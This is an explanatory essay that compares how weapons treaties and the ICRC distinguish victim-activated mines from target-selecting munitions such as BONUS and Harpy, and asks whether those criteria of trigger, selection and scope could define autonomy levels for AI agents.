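# Can the line between victim-activated and target-selecting weapons define autonomy levels for AI agents?

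## The weapons, the agents and the question

Weapons law distinguishes devices that their victims set off from weapons that look for targets. The standard victim-activated weapon is the land mine, which explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of the person or vehicle it harms, without any action by an operator at that moment. A target-selecting weapon can find possible targets around it and select which to attack, within criteria that people set beforehand. Some loitering munitions, which fly over an area for some time before striking, are target-selecting weapons. Treaties and military practice also limit how long, where and how often such weapons may act.

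An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for instance by sending messages, changing files or spending money. Some agents need a person's approval for every action, while others run unattended for hours. Companies and regulators therefore want autonomy levels, which rank systems by how far they act without human involvement. It is an open question whether the lines that lawyers drew for mines and munitions can help define those levels.

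Two treaties and one organisation recur in the weapons debate. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 United Nations treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines altogether for the states that join it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation mandated to prevent suffering in armed conflict by promoting and strengthening international humanitarian law, which governs how parties may fight.

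### From activation to explosion

A rifle or an ordinary bomb applies force at a place and time that a person has picked. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Richard Moyes for the British not-for-profit Article 36, contrasts such weapons with those that apply force to a "what". In these weapons, a sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if they match a stored pattern, called the target profile, such as a weight, a shape or a radar signature. The American think tank CNAS (2021) notes that militaries call this process a "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain".

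Weapons are easier to compare if two steps are added to Moyes's chain, a human act at the beginning and a separate choice among several candidates. The sequence is then activation, detection, matching to a target profile, choice among candidates, and engagement. Activation is the human act after which a system can operate without further human input. Engagement is the application of force. The trigger, which people easily confuse with activation, is the event that makes an already activated system act at a particular moment.

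In a pressure mine, a spring does nearly all of this. A soldier activates the mine by laying and arming it, and it may then lie still for years. Weight on the sensor area compresses the spring. In Moyes's example of a common anti-personnel design, more than 10 kg sets off the charge, while an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kg. The spring is therefore both sensor and target profile, and the profile is crude, since a farmer or a cow fits it as well as a soldier does. There is also hardly any choice among candidates, because the mine harms whoever steps on it first.

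A sensor-fused munition searches a small area below it for a target, usually a vehicle, and fires when it detects one. A typical example is the BONUS artillery shell, which a gun crew can fire from up to 35 km away. Above the target area, the shell releases two munitions that each search up to 32,000 square metres, about four or five football pitches, according to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, explains that each munition spins at an angle as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a tightening spiral. A laser scanner measures the three-dimensional shape of objects below, and an infrared sensor measures their heat. The munition rejects objects that are too high, too low or too wide, or that have the wrong heat signal. If both readings fit, an explosive charge drives a slug of metal into the vehicle's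 thin top armour at more than 2 km per second. Otherwise, the warhead does not fire at a target, and most munitions of this type then destroy themselves.

BAE Systems says the munition moves to attack as soon as it has located a target. So if several tanks are in the footprint, the sweep of the sensors presumably determines which one it hits. But the crew still chooses which group of vehicles to attack. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, stress that a sensor-fused weapon is airborne so briefly that it is useless unless the person firing it already knows of a particular group of vehicles in the target area. Jenzen-Jones recounts an example from the fighting near Kirkuk in April 2003. An American air controller knew that enemy forces were spread along a four-kilometre ridge and called for sixteen sensor-fused bombs, whose munitions then found the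 individual vehicles.

With a loitering munition the person may know much less. The Israeli Harpy attacks air-defence radars. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it flies a search pattern until its seeker detects radar emissions. If the radar meets its stored criteria, the Harpy dives into it and explodes. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the maker's brochure, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Scharre and Horowitz calculate from its range of 500 km and top speed of 185 km per hour that it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. They compare it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars but flies for only about four and a half minutes, so its user has to launch it at a radar already known to be there. They add that a loitering munition's sensor and software need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The person no longer chooses the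 specific target because the munition searches for longer and over a larger area.

| Step | Pressure mine | BONUS (sensor-fused munition) | Harpy (loitering munition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Soldier lays and arms it | Gun crew fires the shell at a known group of vehicles | Crew launches it towards an area |
| Detection | Spring, under the victim's weight | Laser scanner and infrared sensor | Radar-seeking sensor |
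| Matching to a target profile | Spring's resistance | Onboard electronics | Onboard electronics |
| Choice among candidates | No separate step: the first to step on it | Crew picks the group, munition the vehicle | Munition, among radars that meet its criteria |
| Engagement | Mine explodes where it lies | Munition fires a metal slug from above | Munition dives into the radar |

The label "loitering munition" does not determine who fills the fourth row. Harpy's sister weapon, Harop, has the same airframe and launch canister but carries a camera instead of the radar seeker, and an operator picks the target over a data link (The Aviationist, *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions*, 2022). IAI also sells a smaller model, Mini Harpy, with both a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts,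 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions and finds that manufacturers advertise most existing types as needing an operator's authorisation for each strike. Bode and Watts caution that it is unclear whether any army has used even Harpy's autonomous mode in the field.

Most definitions describe an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC includes mines, sensor-fused munitions and certain loitering munitions because the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC adviser Davison writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that "it is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon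 Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) agree that the usual definition covers even landmines, but consider that breadth a flaw. Scharre and Horowitz treat ordinary mines separately because they are simple, cannot move and generally stay where the user knows they are. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "selects".

A weapon's sophistication matters less than one might expect. According to the ICRC, militaries have mostly confined autonomous weapons other than mines to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and supervised by an operator who can intervene. They used mines with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led to the ban. The weapon with the simplest mechanism in the table thus received the strictest rule. This suggests that limits on use achieve much of what people tend to expect from a definition of autonomy.

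### An agent at work

Researchers do not agree on what an AI agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and tool use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more simply as a software system that includes at least one AI model, operates within an environment and takes actions there.

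Suppose the owner of a small online shop connects an agent to the shop's mailbox and payment account, and instructs it to settle refund requests of up to 50 euros. Switching the agent on is the activation. It then waits until a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and that message is the trigger. The agent reads the message and checks whether it is the kind of request the owner had in mind. It finds two lamps among the customer's orders, so it has to pick one before it pays the money back, possibly while the owner is asleep.

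This example contains all five steps of the weapons sequence, with "acting on" an order in place of engaging a target. Like the victim, the customer both triggers the system and is affected by its action, though a refund is a benefit rather than a harm. The matching step differs because a mine compares a force with a threshold, whereas the agent has to interpret an instruction in ordinary language. The owner cannot list in advance every message that will seem to fit that instruction.

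Some agents act on a person's request rather than waiting for an outside event. Feng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks an agent with a web browser and a code editor to help them understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. That request both activates and triggers the agent. The agent then selects sources, datasets and next steps, if its designers allow it. Both patterns appear in *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil. Agents at the bottom of its scale carry out a bounded task only when a person calls them, while those at the top act within policies that people authorised before operation began, with no one supervising the individual steps.

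### What a level is for

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. On this view, the level of autonomy is a design decision, so even a very capable agent can have a low level. In their example, an agent with the same model and tools could either suggest search terms while a person does the research or plan and carry out most of the research itself. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to inform other developers about how an agent behaves and help them assess its risks.

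Companies have a more immediate use for autonomy levels. Zheng and colleagues argue that without shared definitions, an organisation struggles to reason consistently about how much oversight an agent needs, what risk is acceptable and who answers for its mistakes. Their scheme rates what an agent can do separately from what the company permits it to do, much as a capable employee may still need approval to spend money.

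Public authorities are interested for related reasons. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* links these systems' ability to act to a need for stronger oversight and auditability. European law limits agents' independence more directly, since data protection rules and the EU AI Act reserve certain decisions for people, according to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026). Assigning an agent a level would not change who is liable, however. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that British regulators will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence, because an organisation's legal responsibility stays the same however autonomous the agent is. A level would therefore be useful only if it specified what precautions an organisation should take.

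### Three criteria and three disputes

The weapons debate offers three criteria that might define such levels:

- **Who triggers:** whose act, or what event, makes the activated system act at a particular moment. It could be the operator, the person affected, a stranger or a clock.
- **Who selects:** whether a person or the system determines the particular thing that the system acts on.
- **What scope limits apply:** the bounds on what the system may act on, for how long, where and how many times.

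In the refund example, a customer's complaint triggers the agent, which then selects which complaints to refund. The owner has limited the size of each refund and the mailbox the agent can use, but has set no end date and no cap on the number of refunds. A hundred false complaints in one night could therefore cost up to 5,000 euros.

The ICRC and Article 36 developed their ideas for weapons, so applying them to refunds needs its own justification. There has been little exchange between weapons law and research on AI agents. Zheng and colleagues survey earlier ways of defining levels for AI and mention analogies with self-driving cars, the role of the human in the loop, and legal liability, but not weapons law. On the weapons side, Lundgren and Wood come closest to making the connection. They build definitions of autonomous weapons from interchangeable parts and remark that the same scheme,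 with suitable changes, could serve other technologies.

Whether the distinction between trigger and selection can be extended to AI agents depends on three disputes. One is whether it separates agents into different groups at all. An agent that works through many steps is likely to select something at most of them, and the distinction is of little use if nearly every agent counts as selecting. An older distinction from computer science may help. Lassiter and Bent describe reactive agents, which follow fixed condition-action rules much as a mine does, and deliberative agents, which reason over an internal model of their surroundings.

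Another dispute is whether limits on scope carry over from weapons to agents. The ICRC holds that users of an autonomous weapon must assess, when they activate it, whether every strike it might make in the area and period in which it is active would be lawful. That is feasible only if the area, the period and the types of target are narrowly limited. Weapons are physically limited, since a mine stays where it is and a Harpy runs out of fuel, but software has neither constraint. An agent's area would have to be defined by something like its accounts and permissions, and someone would have to choose its time limit.

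The last dispute is whether the result should be a scale of levels. Feng et al. and Zheng et al. each propose five levels. Scharre and Horowitz think the search for a unified scale is futile because the word "autonomy" covers at least three independent things: how a person controls the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. They point out that a mine and a toaster both run on simple mechanical switches with no human in the loop once activated, but pose very different risks.

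## How treaties define mines and exempt some sensor-fused munitions

States have limited victim-activated weapons by treaty since 1907. The main texts are a convention on sea mines, a protocol and then a convention on land mines, and a convention on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that release smaller munitions. None of them ranks weapons by autonomy. The drafters drew lines to protect civilians from particular weapons while keeping others in service. Some lines depend on what sets the weapon off, others on the kind of target it is built for or how long it stays live. In the most recent treaty, they also depend on the number and weight of the munitions.

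### Sea mines, 1907

Hague Convention VIII covers "automatic submarine contact mines", which sit in the water and explode when a ship's hull touches them. The governments that negotiated it stated in the preamble that they thought a ban impossible for the time being, so they agreed on restrictions instead (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian).

Article I of the convention allows a navy to lay drifting mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the minelayer loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. In each case, the weapon must disarm itself at roughly the point when nobody can predict any longer what it will hit. Because the hour starts when control is lost, a crew that stayed with its drifting mines could apparently keep them live indefinitely. The convention does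 not define "control" or "automatic".

The rules are looser for anchored mines that stay in place. The warring parties promise to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time", but the treaty does not specify how long. If they stop watching a minefield, they must notify shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. Article II forbids mining an enemy's coast and ports for the sole purpose of intercepting merchant ships, so the ban does not apply if a navy also has another purpose.

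The treaty had other gaps. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied in a war only if every warring party had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that for this and other reasons the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, although it did influence customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. The article also finds that the word "contact" effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure without touching it. The drafters had defined the weapon by its mechanism, so their definition did not fit mines later built with a different one, even though a merchant crew would see little difference between the two types.

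### Land mines, 1996

On 3 May 1996 the parties to the CCW adopted a stricter version of its 1980 protocol on mines. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface and designed to be "exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person ...". This wording avoids the problem of 1907 because it covers mines triggered by a pressure plate, a tripwire or a magnetic sensor.

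The reference to the ground matters for the comparison with other weapons. A BONUS munition also fires because a vehicle is present, and a Harpy dives because a radar is transmitting. A definition based on the trigger alone would arguably cover both, but they fall outside this one because they act from the air. The treaty therefore separates mines from sensor-fused and loitering munitions by the weapon's location, not by who selects the target.

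The protocol defines booby-traps and "other devices" separately from mines. A booby-trap is also set off by its victim, but it works by deception, killing or injuring someone who disturbs a seemingly harmless object or does something that seems safe. The parties may not attach booby-traps to toys, food, graves or the wounded, among other things. "Other devices" are munitions placed by hand that an operator sets off, on the spot or by remote control, or that go off after a set time. The protocol thus distinguishes between weapons triggered by a victim, an operator or a timer.

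The protocol also sets rules for remotely delivered mines, which are those scattered by artillery, rockets, mortars or aircraft. It exempts mines launched by a land-based system from less than 500 metres away from this category, presumably because the crew still has a fair idea where they land. Armies must record the area and number of the mines they scatter and, unless circumstances prevent it, warn civilians in advance.

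The strictest rules concern lifespan. A technical annex requires every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine to have a mechanism that destroys it and a back-up that disables it when an essential component, typically a battery, runs out. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work as a mine 120 days after it was laid.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate. The annex allows up to 1,000 to remain undestroyed on day 30 and up to 10 to still work on day 120. If none of the 1,000 self-destructs late, the back-up (batteries or similar components) must disable at least 990 of them, a success rate of 99% compared with 90% for the main mechanism. Those 990 still contain explosive, and a clearance team would have to treat each as live because it cannot tell which mines still work. These limits are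 also design standards, and the annex does not require anyone to count failures in the field. It allowed states to postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years.

A time limit of this kind does not protect a person who walks into the area in the first week, when all 10,000 mines may lawfully be live. Moyes (2012) makes this point about anti-vehicle mines in an earlier paper for Article 36, *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons*, arguing that a limited active life prevents indiscriminate harm only if civilians are absent for as long as the weapon works.

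For anti-personnel mines laid by hand, *Amended Protocol II* lets an army choose between limiting how long the mines stay live and limiting where they are laid. Only mines that meet the 30-day and 120-day standards may be laid outside a marked area. The rest, including old designs that stay live for decades, must be kept inside a marked perimeter, which soldiers monitor and which is protected by fencing or other means to keep civilians out. The army must clear these mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties. If an enemy attack drives the army out, it is released from the duties until it regains control, even though the mines may then be unguarded.

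Directional weapons stand on or above the ground and throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees, so they endanger only one side. An army may use them without the marked and fenced perimeter for up to 72 hours if they are in immediate proximity to the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out. The unit must still clear them before leaving. All these conditions must hold at once, so a unit that leaves the weapons behind after ten hours breaks the rule.

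The protocol's rules for anti-vehicle mines are much looser. If an army scatters them remotely, they need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the annex gives no percentages. A back-up mechanism should disable them when they no longer serve their military purpose, which the army is best placed to judge. Anti-vehicle mines laid by hand need no such mechanisms.

### The ban of 1997 and the word "primarily"

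States adopted the Mine Ban Convention in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December. In its preamble, reprinted by the National Academies Press, they welcomed the 1996 protocol restricting mines, but they had decided that restrictions were not enough. The convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, including short-lived ones. The United States wanted an exception for systems that use short-lived anti-personnel mines to protect anti-tank mines, but the other negotiators refused, and it never joined.

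A total ban makes the definition matter more. In 1996 an anti-personnel mine was defined as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off. The ICRC and campaigners worried that a state could avoid the definition by presenting a dual-purpose mine as primarily something else. Several governments explained that they had added "primarily" for a narrower reason, to keep out anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. Many anti-vehicle mines have such a device, which explodes when a person tries to lift or tamper with the mine. Without "primarily", a literal reading might therefore class them as anti-personnel mines.

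The 1997 text solves the two problems separately. It drops "primarily" and defines an anti-personnel mine as any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will injure, incapacitate or kill. A second sentence adds that a mine designed for vehicles does not count as an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. This sentence is often misread, as in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (Sauer, 2024), which says the convention exempts anti-vehicle mines as long as they have no anti-handling devices. The sentence specifically exempts those that do have them.

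The meaning of "designed" is still disputed. Some anti-vehicle mines have tripwires, tilt rods or very sensitive fuses that a person can set off by accident. The ICRC and campaigners judge these mines by how the fuse works, and hold that they fall under the ban whatever their makers call them. Some member states go by what the designer intended, and reply that the convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all. The word "designed" can support either reading.

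The German anti-tank mine PARM shows how engineers can make a mine respond to tanks but not to people or cars. According to Sauer, the mine is hidden beside a road and fires an armour-piercing warhead sideways. Pressure on a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road changes the amount of light inside the cable. A tank changes the light enough to fire the weapon, but a car does not. Sauer concedes that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might press hard enough on one spot to set off the mine. The law treats the mine as an anti-vehicle weapon, though its sensor measures only pressure.

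Moyes objects to this line of thinking. He calls weight a very poor proxy for military status, since a bus can weigh as much as an army lorry. By his account, CCW members spent years discussing stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines but could not agree on how detectable the mines should be, how long they should stay live or how far armies should have to mark and guard them. They also disagreed about the name, with some insisting on "mines other than anti-personnel mines". The exemption for anti-vehicle mines thus reflects a lack of agreement as much as a finding that they are safe. It is hard to justify in principle tolerating a tripwire set off by a bus but not one set off by a pedestrian.

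### One Claymore, two legal results

The Claymore, an American weapon that armies around the world have copied, is the clearest example of a weapon for which the rules depend on the trigger. It is a curved plastic case on short legs, filled with explosive and about 700 steel balls, which it throws forward in an arc of about 60 degrees. A soldier can wire it to a hand-held switch and fire it when an enemy approaches, or connect it to a tripwire and leave.

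A Claymore fired by an operator's switch is lawful under the Mine Ban Convention because it does not meet the definition of a mine. Fitting a tripwire makes it a banned anti-personnel mine, even if the explosive, the steel balls and the person in front of it are the same. The 1996 protocol classes the operator-fired version among the "other devices" and the tripwire version as an anti-personnel mine, which may qualify for the 72-hour exemption. A soldier guarding a tripwire Claymore for one night could therefore comply with the protocol and still violate the convention.

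The usual justification is that an operator can see whether a soldier or a child is approaching and decide not to fire, while a tripwire cannot. But the convention does not require the operator to look. Someone who presses the switch at a noise in the dark has not used an anti-personnel mine, though the attack may break other rules of war. The definition depends on whose act sets off the explosion, and general law covers how well that person judged. This is a practical advantage for a treaty, because inspectors can check a Claymore for a tripwire fuse more easily than they can check what a soldier saw. Several member states that keep Claymores have accordingly told the others that theirs work only on an operator's command.

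### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Convention. Withdrawal takes six months, so it took effect for the three Baltic states in December 2025, for Finland in January 2026 and for Poland in February 2026. If a country is in an armed conflict, the convention postpones its withdrawal until the conflict ends. Ukraine, which was at war, instead declared in 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation, and other members dispute whether that is legal.

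In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal for military reasons. Their joint statement cited the increased threat from Russia and Belarus and their forces' need for more freedom in choosing weapons. They complained that the definition covered a weapon they might now need, not that it was unclear or covered the wrong devices.

The convention had never barred the Baltic states, Finland and Poland from using anti-vehicle mines. Sauer reported in October 2024, before any of the five had announced a withdrawal, that they were preparing defensive lines and that mapped, networked anti-vehicle mines were central to the effort. He traces this interest to 2023, when Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive. Leaving the convention let them use anti-personnel mines as well. Because the convention allows no reservations, a government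 that wanted only one kind of anti-personnel mine, such as a guarded tripwire Claymore, still had to leave altogether.

All five remain parties to the 1996 protocol, so its 30-day and 120-day standards, fencing rules and 72-hour exemption, which the ban had made irrelevant to them, apply again. In effect, these states have returned from a rule about the trigger to rules about time and place.

### Cluster munitions, 2008

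A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, over an area that can be as large as several football fields. Submunitions that fail to explode remain dangerous for years, as mines do. In May 2008, 107 governments met in Dublin to ban the weapon, or at least the versions that caused "unacceptable harm" to civilians, a phrase they had already agreed on.

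The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) produced defines a cluster munition as one that disperses or releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. It does not apply to mines, so mines scattered from a shell stay under the mine treaties. Article 2(2)(c) then takes certain weapons out of the definition if they meet all of five conditions:

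1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each of them weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it.
5. Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for instance when its battery runs out.

The conditions address two dangers named in the provision's opening words, indiscriminate effects over an area and unexploded submunitions. The first three mainly limit area effects, and the last two mainly reduce the danger from unexploded submunitions. The self-destruction requirement resembles the one for scattered mines but specifies no percentages or deadline in days.

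Two European artillery shells, the French-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155, pass the test. John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations' disarmament institute who followed the talks in person, notes in *Unacceptable Harm* (2009) that they escape the ban because each releases two sensor-fused submunitions with self-destruct features. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon fails the test because it carries too many submunitions and each weighs less than 4 kg. Its submunitions look for individual vehicles in much the same way as those of BONUS, and its maker, Textron, argued that they had several safeguards to make them inert if they failed. The American air controller near Kirkuk in 2003 called in this type of bomb, which a member of the convention could not use today.

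Jenzen-Jones says these shells should technically count as cluster munitions, even though their submunitions behave very differently from older ones. The exemption is therefore a legal decision about which cluster munitions to tolerate. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*, the aim was to cover every type that posed a humanitarian problem while leaving out sensor-fused munitions with few submunitions and higher reliability.

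### The argument over the exemption

Many delegations in Dublin wanted no exemption. The Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records the main debate, held on 26 May. Costa Rica, Mexico, Honduras and others asked to delete the whole exemption paragraph. Jamaica doubted that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm and feared a loophole for more advanced models. Venezuela saw no proof that meeting every criterion would keep a weapon from being indiscriminate. Laos, where unexploded American submunitions still injure people decades after the bombing, wanted more specific evidence before agreeing.

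Several delegations disliked criteria based on hardware, whether or not they accepted an exemption in principle. Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions arbitrary and complained that the draft favoured one launch technique. Slovakia could not see why a self-destruct mechanism had to be electronic. Austria supported deleting the paragraph but was willing to discuss its wording. It objected that delegates were setting abstract criteria without knowing the effects of future weapons, and proposed wording based on effects and a duty to report on new weapons. Finland and Benin warned that new technology would make the criteria obsolete.

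Supporters replied that the harm came from particular characteristics of the weapons. Germany wanted to ban munitions that attack an area and allow those that attack a specific target. The United Kingdom noted that the ICRC itself had attributed the harm to inaccuracy, unreliability and use in massive numbers. It argued that without precise criteria, each government would decide for itself which weapons were prohibited. Australia added that armies would still have targets to attack after a ban, so too broad a ban might encourage them to develop something worse.

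The ICRC took a position between the two. It told delegates that submunitions differed from landmines because they were not designed to fail on impact or to target civilians, and that the problem came from their characteristics, not their inherent nature. It supported an exemption only if a munition had to meet all the conditions. It also backed Norway's proposed weight limit, reasoning that states might otherwise make up for a limit on numbers by other means.

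Self-interest also shaped the weight limits. Borrie writes that many people in the room knew that most of the proposed exemptions had little humanitarian justification and were attempts by delegations to keep weapons they already stockpiled. France wanted an upper weight limit so that the definition would exclude the heavy submunitions of its runway-attack weapon, APACHE. Norway proposed both an upper and a lower limit. The New Zealand ambassador Don MacKay, who led the talks on the definition, left weight out of his draft because delegates had hardly discussed it, but it returned after Norway circulated an explanation. The ICRC's reason for the lower limit is still a good one, but bargaining partly determined the line between BONUS and the American bomb, and a munition does not become safe at 4 kg.

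The change to the condition about targets during the talks matters more for autonomy. MacKay's draft required each submunition to be able to "locate and engage a point target within a pre-defined area". Morocco found "point target" too vague, and Spain asked for a definition of the area. Jim Burke, an Irish officer, tried a definition adapted from NATO's and a rewording of the condition. The final text uses "a single target object" and no longer mentions an area. The convention therefore limits how many targets each submunition may attack but not how much ground it may search. Its limit on the number of submunitions applies to each shell, not each attack, so a battery can lawfully release a hundred submunitions by firing fifty BONUS shells.

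Campaigners for a ban were divided over whether to help write an exemption they opposed. Moyes, one of their negotiators, who later wrote *Target profiles*, argued that a cluster munition is defined by spreading explosive force across an area. Borrie explains that this argument provided a basis for exempting weapons like SMArt 155 while covering everything else under discussion. The campaigners also relied on the paragraph's opening words, because one could argue from them that the ban covered a weapon that met all the conditions but still caused the effects named there. In the final version, these words read more like a statement of purpose than a sixth condition, so the argument would be difficult to win.

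On 28 May the delegates accepted the treaty as a package. The Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records that Jamaica still thought the exemption should not be there, Honduras had a difficulty with it, and Austria suggested that later meetings check whether it worked. The Irish president of the conference said that the definition banned every cluster munition ever used in armed conflict. If he was right, the exemption covered only weapons that had never been used in war, and nobody could yet provide the evidence the sceptics demanded.

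Four years later Moyes complained that manufacturers and governments still had not made clear whether the heat of a civilian vehicle might set off SMArt 155 or BONUS. The convention does not oblige them to, because it requires a design that detects a single object but sets no standard for recognising the right one. A submunition that reliably found and destroyed one ambulance would satisfy the third condition and keep its exemption, even though the attack would be unlawful under other rules.

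The definition has had some influence outside the treaty. The United States has not joined, but its 2017 policy allows the purchase of new cluster munitions that meet any one of three tests, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. One of those tests is that the convention does not prohibit the munition. In April 2018 the US Army ordered 1,250 BONUS shells for 71 million dollars, or almost 57,000 dollars each.

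### What the lines turn on

| Treaty | What the line turns on | Restricted or banned | Outside the restriction or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Contact trigger, lifespan | Drifting contact mine still live an hour after loss of control | Influence mine |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Trigger, target type, lifespan, guarded area | Scattered anti-personnel mine without self-destruction | Munition that attacks from the air |
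| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Trigger, target type | Claymore with a tripwire | Claymore fired by an operator, anti-vehicle mine |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Number, weight, single target, lifespan | American Sensor Fuzed Weapon | BONUS, SMArt 155 |

The two bans treat machine targeting in opposite ways. Under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, a lawful Claymore becomes a prohibited mine when the operator is taken out of the firing decision, whereas the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some submunitions partly because they can find a target by themselves. The drafters compared each weapon with its likely alternative. A tripwire replaces a person who might have held fire, while the sensors in BONUS replace a scatter of charges that would have exploded regardless of what lay below. The same degree of independence can therefore count for or against a system, depending on what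 it replaces.

None of the four treaties defines autonomy or mentions loitering munitions. The Harpy, for example, is not a mine because it flies, and it is not a cluster munition because it carries only one warhead. As the ICRC stresses, the general rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets still bind its user, but humanitarian law has no explicit rule for autonomous weapons. Moyes warned about this gap as early as 2012. He argued that if states accept anti-vehicle mines where civilians may drive, the same logic would permit armed machines that move around and strike military and civilian vehicles at random, provided that a commander had judged the expected harm proportionate when sending them out.

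## Whether a mine selects its target: two readings

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon system rest on two verbs, "select" and "engage". The disagreement over mines is about selecting, since nobody disputes that a mine engages its target. If a soldier buries a pressure mine and a lorry drives over it weeks later, no person chose that lorry. The ICRC concludes that the mine is an autonomous weapon, though a crude one. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, concludes that the mine selected nothing, because a device that goes off under a load makes no choice.

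Whether a mine selects its target affects which existing rules governments can apply to newer weapons. If a mine and a Harpy are the same kind of weapon, the mine treaties are precedents for regulating newer ones. Otherwise, those treaties are a separate body of law that addresses a different problem.

### A match that sets off the strike

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". It explains that after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the force, on the basis of a generalised target profile. The sensors may measure heat, shape, speed, sound or weight, among other things, and a pressure mine measures only weight. The technology can be rudimentary and need not involve AI. The ICRC therefore calls victim-activated mines and booby-traps "rudimentary autonomous weapons", in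 contrast to mines that an operator detonates.

The definition covers mines, sensor-fused munitions, some loitering munitions, the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and the systems that protect tanks in a similar way. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that people have already defined, as well as software that only advises a commander.

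The ICRC does not explain separately what "select" means. In its account, a weapon selects a target whenever sensor data fit the profile and a strike follows. The ICRC is concerned that the user knows so little about the coming strike. That concern does not arise with an artillery shell that has a proximity fuse. The shell also explodes in response to a sensor reading, but the gunner has picked the place and knows almost to the second when it will arrive. The user's ignorance therefore seems to matter more to this definition than the sensor.

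### Judging every strike beforehand

Many rules of humanitarian law apply to "attacks". The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack when a weapon can strike several times over several hours. It considers each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object to be a separate attack, which began when a human activated the weapon.

The ICRC gives two reasons. First, the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation, because the weapon needs no human input afterwards. Second, mines serve as a legal model as well as an example, because *Amended Protocol II*, the 1996 protocol on mines, already applies several of the usual rules on attacks at the moment when a soldier places a mine.

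This is why the ICRC wants the user to judge every possible strike when activating the weapon. A commander attacking a bridge has to assess only that bridge, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to assess everything that might fit the target profile and allow for foreseeable changes between activation and any strike.

A calculation shows why this demand leads to tight limits. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in a thousand for its military target, and that these errors are independent. If ten civilian lorries come within its reach, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If a thousand do, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, even though the sensor is equally accurate. A commander can lower the risk by choosing a smaller area, a shorter period or an emptier place.

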